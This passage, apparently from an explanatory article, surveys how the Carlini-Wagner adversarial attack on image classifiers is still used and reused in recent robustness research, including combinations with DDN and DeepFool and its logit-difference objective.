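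The study doesn't show whether adding Carlini-Wagner would have helped. An attack's individual score doesn't reliably predict whether it will improve a combination. DDN tied for first in AttackBench under $L_2$, but the selected $L_2$ combination included no passes of it, presumably because the other attacks already covered the images on which it did well. On the MNIST network in the DDN comparison, however, pooling the results of Carlini-Wagner, DDN and DeepFool found closer adversarial examples than any of the three did alone.

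### Where researchers still use it

Some recent work still uses the attack as a standard baseline. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) uses it alongside PGD and AutoAttack because all three are well established. The paper tests image networks that subtract one attention map from another to suppress irrelevant detail. It describes PGD or Carlini-Wagner with ε up to 8/255 as a typical setting, but the 2016 attack has no ε, so the name here may refer to a fixed-budget version.

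The logit difference from the Carlini-Wagner attack is used more widely than the attack itself. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list Carlini-Wagner among the known attacks. They define the most adversarial image within ε as the one where the highest wrong-class logit exceeds the correct-class logit by the most. This applies the difference Carlini and Wagner introduced to attacks with a fixed perturbation budget.

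Researchers who need minimum distances under other norms may now choose a later attack instead of Carlini-Wagner. For example, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) used FMN as its minimum-distance $L_1$ attack, alongside two fixed-budget attacks, APGD and SLIDE.
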